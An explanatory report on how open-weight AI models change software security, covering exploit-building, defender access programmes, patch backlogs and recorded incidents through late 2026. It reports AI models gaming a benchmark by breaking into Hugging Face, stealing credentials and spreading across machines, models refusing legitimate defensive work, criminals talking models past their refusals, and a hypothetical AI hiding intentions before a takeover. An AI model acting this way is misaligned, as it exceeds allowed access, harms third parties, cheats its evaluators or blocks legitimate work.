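In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared several open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. He ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and examined whether a different harness would help. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, an older relative of GLM-5.3, matched Opus throughout.

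A harness also determines what information the model receives. CyberGym's four levels differ in how much information the agent gets about the bug it has to trigger. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same harness throughout, the success rate rose from 3.45 per cent at the level with the least information to 17.12 per cent at the level with the most. A published fix helps an attacker in much the same way, by providing information about the bug.

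Training matters as well. Z.ai used Claude Code to test GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which share a base model, on CyberGym. GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7 per cent. Since the harness was the same, most of the difference presumably came from the additional training, which fits Iozzo's finding that training after the base model is built mattered more than architecture.

Because the harness affects what a model can do, it is harder to judge whether the model is safe to publish. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models have been able to build exploits from fixes for a while, given enough time and a good enough harness. A model that can't build exploits in a developer's tests in March could therefore do so in September with a better harness.

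Harnesses are also reusable. An attacker who has built one for GLM-5.3 can connect it to Kimi K3.1 Pro with little extra work, and could sell or share it. The next group would then avoid much of the $100,000 that Epoch AI spent. But GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome even with a well-prepared harness, so there are limits to what a harness can add.

### Reaching victims and making money

Epoch AI's experiment used test computers. A real attacker would have had to get people to visit the web page, for instance by sending out links or breaking into a popular site. According to Xiao and colleagues, after a model has built an exploit, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

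There is less evidence about how well open-weight models handle this part of an attack. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, but AsiaOne reports that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Ignoring instructions would be a serious drawback for a criminal who needs an agent to avoid anything that might set off an alarm.

None of these tests covered the last step, turning access into money. A thief who obtains the cookies that keep people logged in to websites may be able to enter their accounts, but still has to find something valuable there and steal it without being caught. Spies can skip this step because they want the information itself.

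Cheaper exploits reduce the number of victims a criminal needs to break even. Suppose each victim is worth $10 on average. An exploit that costs $1,000 then needs 100 victims, while one that costs $100,000 needs 10,000. If one visitor in 50 uses the vulnerable version of Firefox, the criminal has to attract 5,000 people to the page to recover the cost of the cheaper exploit and 500,000 for the more expensive one. A small gang might attract 5,000 visitors before the next update, but it would be much harder to attract 500,000 without someone noticing.

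## What open-weight models give defenders

A volunteer who maintains a free photo viewer can download the same open-weight model as a gang that wants to attack the viewer's users. People who favour open release argue that it lets defenders search for flaws cheaply, keep their work private, avoid unhelpful refusals, and start work without a supplier's approval. Closed developers have tried to help defenders by giving selected organisations early access to their strongest models.

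### Cheap searches for flaws

Few volunteer projects can pay for a professional security review. In 2026 the security company Forescout found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 could handle basic security tasks for less than $0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to $25 per million output tokens at the time.

A project can also buy its own machine. The software developer jyn estimates that the hardware to run GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, costs between $5,000 and $15,000. One user got about 20 tokens per second, or roughly 1.7 million a day, from a graphics processor that cost about $6,000. That speed suits a small program better than a large one.

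A cheap search can still waste a volunteer's time if the model reports flaws that aren't there. Forescout gave eight models an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs Wi-Fi login pages, and asked each to find a flaw that would let an outsider run commands. Its researchers already knew of some such flaws. Opus 4.6 found a real flaw in three of its five runs, including one the researchers had missed. DeepSeek found one in only one run. The other four open-weight models, which included Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, produced only false alarms in all five runs.

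Semgrep's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that newer open-weight models are better at this. Software around the model can also remove many of the false alarms. Forescout later ran a set of Claude agents and conventional scanning tools on the latest version of OpenNDS, which raised 72 warnings and discarded 66 of them. Another agent tested the remaining six against a running copy of the program and ruled out four. The last two were real, previously unknown flaws. An open-weight model could do similar checks, although Forescout didn't test that.

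People who don't want to set any of this up can use a service such as OpenVuln, which scans code with GLM-5.3, but they must let the service see their code. Z.ai released OpenVuln alongside the model, according to an article on traeai.

### Secret code and refused requests

A company that scans its products with a model hosted by an outside provider may give that provider both its source code and a list of the weak points in it. If a contract with the provider isn't enough protection, the company can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

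Refusals are harder to solve by contract because the provider's filters often can't identify who is asking. A request for an exploit looks much the same whether the target is the customer's own product or a stranger's. In Forescout's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit-writing tasks, even though they came from a public training game. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its filters can "block legitimate defensive work".

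OpenAI also measured how often its models comply with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them. Such refusals block many attackers, but also the professional testers whom companies hire to attack their systems.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

From July 9 to July 13, 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where many developers share their weights. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the models on the ExploitGym benchmark, and that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. The models reached some internal datasets, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

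Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alarms, and this helped it notice the intrusion. Its staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the intruder had touched, which credentials it had used, and which events were decoys.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, using the providers' services. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this failed because the analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked those requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face later named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and complained that their safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one" (quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight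 models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026).

The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They report that they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the credentials in it, never left the company. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. That is a weakness when the user is a criminal, but it was useful to Hugging Face.

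The incident is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because a provider of closed models could approve defenders in advance. In May, Anthropic had announced a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals. Approval under such a programme might have prevented many of the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data to another company. The estimate of hours instead of days doesn't show that GLM-5.2 worked better than a closed model would have without refusals.

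Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A company that already has engineers and AI chips can follow that advice more easily than a small hospital can.

Closed models that OpenAI was running carried out the intrusion, so the incident is not evidence about attacks with open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats it as a sign of what models can do when developers remove the safeguards against hacking.

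### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, began with about 50 organisations whose software much of the internet depends on, including Cisco and Cloudflare. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

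As with Z.ai's findings, outsiders can't check most of the 10,000. Anthropic does give error rates for a separate search of open-source software. Reviewers examined 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved the rating.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected to Anthropic's withholding of details and pointed out that hardly any of the flaws had been patched.

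In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose booking software runs in 3,000 dental practices would be far too small to qualify on that basis.

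Anthropic knew that Project Glasswing left out many defenders. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced security tools. If that number were 200,000, the project's roughly 200 participants would make up about 0.1 per cent of it. Some defenders outside the project still benefited, because Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects on their behalf.

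### Daybreak and the question of who decides

OpenAI's Daybreak programme admits more people, though CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as "still carefully gated". Since August it has had two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual outer filters, for work such as reviewing code and investigating attacks. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less often.

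The two levels of access differ greatly. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 per cent with Blue access, barely more than the 1.5 per cent for ordinary customers, because the model still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. A tester who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable therefore needs Red access. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and sign legal statements. Individuals must also use a physical security key.

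OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. That group is broader than Glasswing's list, but registering doesn't guarantee a place.

In both programmes, the supplier decides who counts as a defender, and a government can overrule it. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that American officials restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models over cybersecurity concerns and later allowed a limited return. A defender who has downloaded a model doesn't risk losing access to it this way.

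Z.ai used this argument to promote GLM-5.3. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, the company's position is that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai stood to gain from the argument, and it also gave selected partners the model before everyone else. But the dental software company could download it two weeks later without asking anybody.

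What that company could not get was the head start of several months that Glasswing's partners had.

### From a report to a repair

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The maintainer has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, and check that it doesn't break anything else. Other companies may then have to build the fixed code into their own products.

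Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker create a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a camera that contains the old version remains vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and the owner installs it.

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security website, preserved the totals from May.

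| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between the two dates, but Anthropic reported nearly 3,500 more, so the backlog tripled. If maintainers kept fixing flaws at that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

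This backlog may be overstated. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. More reports are likely, however, because the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had produced by November.

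Many of the people receiving these reports are unpaid. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, partly because of a growing number of bug reports, many written by AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

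AI can also write the fixes. OpenAI reports that Daybreak's work on 41 open-source projects produced 858 findings and 263 patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches, only one for every six findings.

Companies can patch code they own much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its scanning tool launched. It attributes the difference mainly to these companies fixing their own code and not having to wait for volunteers.

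The last step, installing the fix, can be the slowest. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. A power company may have to send someone to each site, or update its machines a few at a time to avoid an outage. As jyn points out, a corrected Linux kernel doesn't help a grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. An industry commentator quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap attack tools to do the most damage to old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, because their owners rarely patch them and often don't know what equipment they have.

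### When wide access helps defence or attack

An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but a defender who owns the code can search it first. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who starts early can fix many of them before the attacker finds them. There is some evidence of this overlap in Anthropic's records, where Garrity identified 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

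However, repairing only some of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose a model can find 60 flaws in a program and an attacker has a 12 per cent chance of turning each one into a working exploit, which was GLM-5.3's success rate on ExploitGym.

| Share of the 60 flaws repaired | Flaws left | Chance that at least one exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 53 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 30 | 98% |
| 90% | 6 | 54% |
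| 98% | 1 | 12% |

Repairing half of the flaws barely reduces the danger, because nearly all of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. This assumes that the attacker tries every flaw and that success with one doesn't affect the chances with another, so the exact percentages mean little. But it shows why a 12 per cent repair rate, about the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports, leaves attackers many flaws to exploit.

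Wide access therefore favours defence when the same organisation can find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes. Mozilla can search Firefox for flaws, correct them and send the new version to users automatically. Developers gain even more by checking code before they release it, since attackers never get a chance to exploit a flaw caught at that stage. Many Glasswing partners already do this. A small software company without access to Mythos could do the same with GLM-5.3, and having an engineer free to handle the results would matter more than its finances.

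Access to open-weight models helps attackers more than defenders when flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed that even Mozilla's browser was vulnerable between the time fixes were published and the time they were shipped. Old cameras and industrial machines are more exposed because they may never be fixed. Attackers also don't need permission to exploit the flaws they find. Forescout reports that criminals on underground forums have mostly switched from specialised hacking models to commercial services and open-weight models that they run themselves, and that experienced members now coach beginners.

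Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, so they could benefit from a private model that helps with many of them. Better bug-finding alone would not offset that benefit. Defenders can likewise use AI for detection and investigation as well as code review, as Hugging Face did. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer in an attack that involved a stolen email account and fake phone calls rather than a software flaw.

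Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, about as long as the average serious flaw takes to patch. That might have been enough time for a maintainer to fix one reported flaw, but probably not twenty. A longer delay would help only maintainers who had access to a capable model during that time and enough people to make the repairs.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is more optimistic. Lambert had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview openly in April. After a surge of serious disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by that view, though nervously, and expected an expensive period of repair. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly help attackers, but they also accept that its abilities can help defenders.

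When nobody will patch a piece of equipment, defenders have to make its flaws harder to reach. A hospital can put its old scanners on a separate network, require a second login step for staff who connect from outside, and keep logs that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends strengthening controls like these because they don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time. A model can help set up these controls, but the hospital still needs someone who knows where the scanners are.

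## What harm has been recorded so far

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. By early December, about 14 weeks later, there appeared to be no public evidence linking the model to a major attack. But that autumn, researchers disclosed some of the most serious software flaws in years, hackers stole billions of dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange, and hundreds of organisations took their own websites offline as a precaution. AI helped to find the most serious flaws, but the people who found them named only closed models.

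### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it wrote that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the consequences "could be severe". The prediction about proliferation came true 143 days later, when Z.ai published a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The claim that the consequences "could be severe" is almost impossible to disprove, because mild consequences would also be consistent with it.

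Lambert quotes two bolder forecasts from the same week. In one, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". He didn't say how much damage would count as a disaster, or how soon it would come. On a fair reading, he would be right if a leak caused harm far beyond ordinary cybercrime, and wrong if attackers had the model for a long time and losses stayed near their usual level.

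The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that Mythos would give attackers new exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth", and that chaos would follow. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the 18 Firefox fixes, so it couldn't exploit every flaw, but an attacker needs only one exploit per program. Chaos is harder to define, but it should at least mean that ordinary people lose services they rely on.

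In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, made a milder forecast. They warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of Wiblin's and Mowshowitz's forecasts, which were about Mythos in April. It is weaker than Mythos Preview on some tests, and it arrived after defenders had spent months looking for flaws, so a leak in April would have been more dangerous. A disaster after GLM-5.3's release would have strongly supported the forecasts, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against them.

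### PHP2Shell

In the week of October 19, people online began calling the month "Black October". *AI Is Changing Everything About Hacking. No One Knows What Happens Next* (Koebler, 2026) lists serious security problems at six companies and projects within a few days, including the web software Node.js and the media server Plex. PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, got the most attention.

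About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP. Jacobson (2026) explains in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* that the flaws were in PHP itself rather than in any one site's code, so an attacker who exploited them could take control of the computer hosting a site.

The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models are closed. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024 but believed that nobody could exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

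Others could repeat the discovery quickly. According to Dan Lorenc, quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his team, which helped test the fixes, found the same problem in one night after hearing that something was coming up in PHP. They asked an unnamed leading model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". The tip narrowed the search a great deal, but a criminal who heard the same rumour could have tried the same thing.

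Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to October 17, four days before PHP released its patches. Whittaker suggests that these attackers either stole the details of the flaws or found them on their own, but it is unknown whether they used AI.

After the announcement on October 21, the network company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell within 45 minutes, and later millions. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that a day later German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts. Within a week, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the American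 government.

Mass break-ins had still not occurred by the end of October. Whittaker credits the researchers and large web hosts, who mostly kept the flaws secret while preparing fixes, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

The precautions caused more visible disruption than the attacks. Reinboth explains in *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt* that the government websites that disappeared in late October went offline out of fear of a hack, not because of one. The organisations that feared a takeover of their servers included the port of Rotterdam, London's Metropolitan Police, Japan's largest bank and 32 British public services.

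PHP2Shell also shows how a closed model can contribute to harm without attackers using it, because once a flaw is public, an attacker no longer needs a model that can find it. In July, a researcher had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over sites that run WordPress, the publishing software. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* reports that attackers were soon exploiting those flaws too.

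### GitLab, Binance and the November outages

In October, GitLab, a platform where programmers store and test code, fixed two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The second flaw affected versions going back 12 years.

An attacker used a maximum-severity GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a volunteer project that makes a small version of the Linux operating system. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attack as exploitation, while *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls it an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw remained in the Ruby software GitLab runs on. There seems to be no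 public evidence about whether the attacker used AI, open-weight or closed.

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that American investigators blamed North Korea. Futurism reports that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

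The tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the rest of the theft needed no AI, and that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. No open-weight model is known to have played a part. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency is a poor guide to new dangers because the industry has a long history of thefts. Even so, a $6.3 billion loss to a hostile state is the sort Wiblin might have had in mind, though the theft would support his forecast only if it depended on abilities like those of Mythos.

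From November 11 to 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and others. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. AI may have contributed indirectly. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

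### Criminals and states using open-weight models

The clearest public case of an attacker using an open-weight model predates GLM-5.3. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on organisations in Asia. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, so this case doesn't establish that publishing the weights helped the attacker.

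Criminals have also shown interest in GLM-5.2. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others told it they wanted to protect their company from attacks. Forescout also found forum members running open-weight models themselves.

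Baker said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs that researchers had seen in real attacks "just aren't that good right now". He said this two months before GLM-5.3 was released, so the quality may have improved since.

Much of the other commentary is about what attackers could do. Travis Lanham, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that GLM-5.2 could help an intruder move through a network like an elite human attacker. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, said criminals could now build their own tools for writing scam emails instead of buying them. Both claims are plausible, but neither describes an actual attack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. This is also an argument about risk, not a documented case of open-weight models in use.

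In other cases, investigators found signs of AI without publicly naming a model. Google reported in May that hackers had used AI to discover and develop a zero-day exploit for mass attacks. TweakTown's *Google finds hackers using AI to discover and develop a zero-day exploit* notes that Google ruled out its own Gemini. The hackers could have used any other capable model, open or closed.

In October, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion at a European government agency. The attackers reached password data and the secrets behind two-step logins within two hours. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that they had wrapped each batch of commands in headings that would make the results easy for an AI model to read. A human programmer might add such headings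 to a script too, so they suggest but do not prove that the attackers used AI. Unit 42 first thought the attackers got in through PHP2Shell, but later withdrew that claim because it could not confirm it.

### Why private use is hard to see

A victim's logs record the commands that reached its machines, but not which model wrote them or where it ran. The provider of a closed model can match suspicious requests to an account and publish what it found, but nobody can do that when an attacker runs GLM-5.2 on a rented server. Lanham describes this as working with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Investigators may identify the model only if the attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving the server unprotected or boasting on a forum.

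The public record probably understates the use of open-weight models compared with closed ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-assisted break-ins, half use closed services and half use private copies of open-weight models. If providers detect and report 40 per cent of the first group, and investigators identify the model in 2 per cent of the second, the public will hear about 20 cases involving closed models and one involving an open-weight model.

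This is a reason to distrust comparisons between the two kinds of model, but it isn't evidence of many hidden attacks. The record would look much the same if few criminals had downloaded GLM-5.3.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, although people had described it as a weapon that would destabilise society. He based this on GLM-5.3, which later reached what he considers the same threshold. More than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that an April leak would have caused more incidents, but no sudden jump in risk. He also argued that people who warned about open weights were in effect predicting unprecedented damage from current models, and that events could now prove them wrong.

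The weak step in the argument is using events in August to judge what would have happened in April. By the time attackers had GLM-5.3, Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, and other companies had repaired their own products. If Mythos Preview had leaked when Anthropic announced it in early April, attackers could have struck before most of these repairs reached users. This objection is weaker for open-source projects, since maintainers were known to have fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Attackers with GLM-5.3 could still look for most of the rest.

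PHP2Shell supports both sides. The flaws existed in April, and an attacker with a good enough model might have found them before any defender was looking. But by August a publicly available model could help find them, and there was no wave of mass attacks before the patch. That model had safeguards, which a leaked Mythos might soon have lost.

Lambert published the claim a few weeks before Black October, and critics answered that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. He replied on October 30 by quoting forecasts from Wiblin, Anthropic and Mowshowitz, though he considered Mowshowitz's more reasonable than the other two. He had never dismissed the danger entirely. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had conceded that hacking was a more nuanced case than earlier, more hypothetical scares about open models, such as biological weapons.

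Lambert still largely stood by his claim in the October essay, but he admitted he should have defined "fine" and doubted it was the right word for "a forced industry update to a new way of working with software". He now distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and thinks events so far belong in the first category.

That distinction makes his claim easier to test, but some events are hard to classify. When a public service shuts its website to avoid an attack, for example, the public loses the service even though no one has attacked it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Black October had strained the specialists who respond to break-ins. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, but it could equally mean that the specialists would have struggled to handle a second emergency in the same week.

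Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason for not acting in advance. It predicts that criminals using open-weight models will cause billions of dollars in damage, but argues that society can see this harm and respond to it. Waiting for proof would be foolish with a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, it says, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. The argument for waiting works for theft and ransomware, which victims notice even when nobody can identify the model, but less well for spying, which a victim may not discover for years.

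### What a few months of data can show

An attacker can't do much damage with a model on the day it comes out. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox took a long time to prepare, and criminals also have to reach victims and make money from them. The Binance thieves prepared for months, so they may well have started before anyone could download GLM-5.3, though they could have used it later. Other operations that began in September may not have been discovered yet.

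Fourteen weeks is also a short time to look for rare events. The table shows the probability of seeing no major attack in that time if such attacks happened at random, for various average rates.

| Average rate of major attacks | Chance of none in 14 weeks |
|---|---|
| One a month | 4% |
| One every three months | 34% |
| One a year | 76% |
| One every five years | 95% |

The lack of any major attack traced to GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence against a rate of one a month, but hardly any evidence against one a year. The evidence is even weaker if most attacks are never traced to a model. If investigators could identify the model in only a quarter of cases, the true rates could be four times those in the table and the chance of seeing no traced attacks would be the same.

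Some attackers also work slowly to avoid being noticed. The security company CYFIRMA described a suspected North Korean campaign against 216 PHP servers that were not fully patched. The operators scanned the servers gradually from 21 hijacked machines and abandoned a machine at the first sign of blocking. CYFIRMA had only moderate confidence in the link to North Korea, and The Hacker News does not mention an AI model in its account of the scanning.

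Defenders' work makes the record harder to interpret. Mowshowitz compares PHP2Shell to the year 2000 bug, which caused few failures partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. After the PHP announcement, staff at the Internet Archive, a free digital library, worked through the night. They used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP and simulated attacks using models running on their own machines. The site was back within a day. Without efforts like these, the same flaws could have done far more damage, so the small number of known break-ins reflects how well defenders responded as well as how serious the threat was.

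Defenders may not be able to keep this up. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Many servers will also never get the official fix. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security company Mallory counted about 884,000 servers the day before the patch that reported a version of PHP too old for official updates, or 59 per cent of those that reported any version. Some owners will have upgraded or obtained a fix elsewhere, but attackers can keep looking for the remaining servers for years.

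## Whether withholding a model reduces risk

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly traced a major attack to GLM-5.3, but that alone doesn't settle whether Z.ai was right to publish it. Withholding a model prevents harm only if attackers would have used it to do something they couldn't do otherwise. Much of the dispute over open weights is therefore about what attackers would have used instead, and for how long.

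### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

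Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst describes the threat and the likely attacker, estimates the risk without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could offset it, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

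"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its own method in February 2024 and found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, and a low one from automated searches for software flaws. The second finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. GLM-5.3's break-ins through Firefox have made that finding out of date, though the method still works.

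The result depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated company network.

| Baseline for an attacker who can't complete any steps alone | Steps that Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|
| No AI at all | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, already public | 6 |
| The leading American closed models, which average 28.5 steps | 0 |

The right baseline for K3 is whatever the attacker would have used without it. Comparing K3 with a world without AI overstates the effect of Moonshot's release by 11 steps, which GLM-5.2 had already made available. The last row's comparison with closed models is also misleading, unless the attacker can get past those models' safeguards.

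### How small increases add up

Even a sensible baseline hides the cumulative increase in risk if it is reset with every release. Suppose each new open-weight model raises yearly losses from cybercrime by 5 per cent over the previous level. Each developer can say that its own release made little difference, yet after 14 releases the losses have nearly doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

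*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases against earlier open releases, since nobody can withdraw the earlier ones. Companies have not agreed on another baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a new model with their own previous one, some with competitors' models, and some with an earlier state of the world. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's policy formally allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models.

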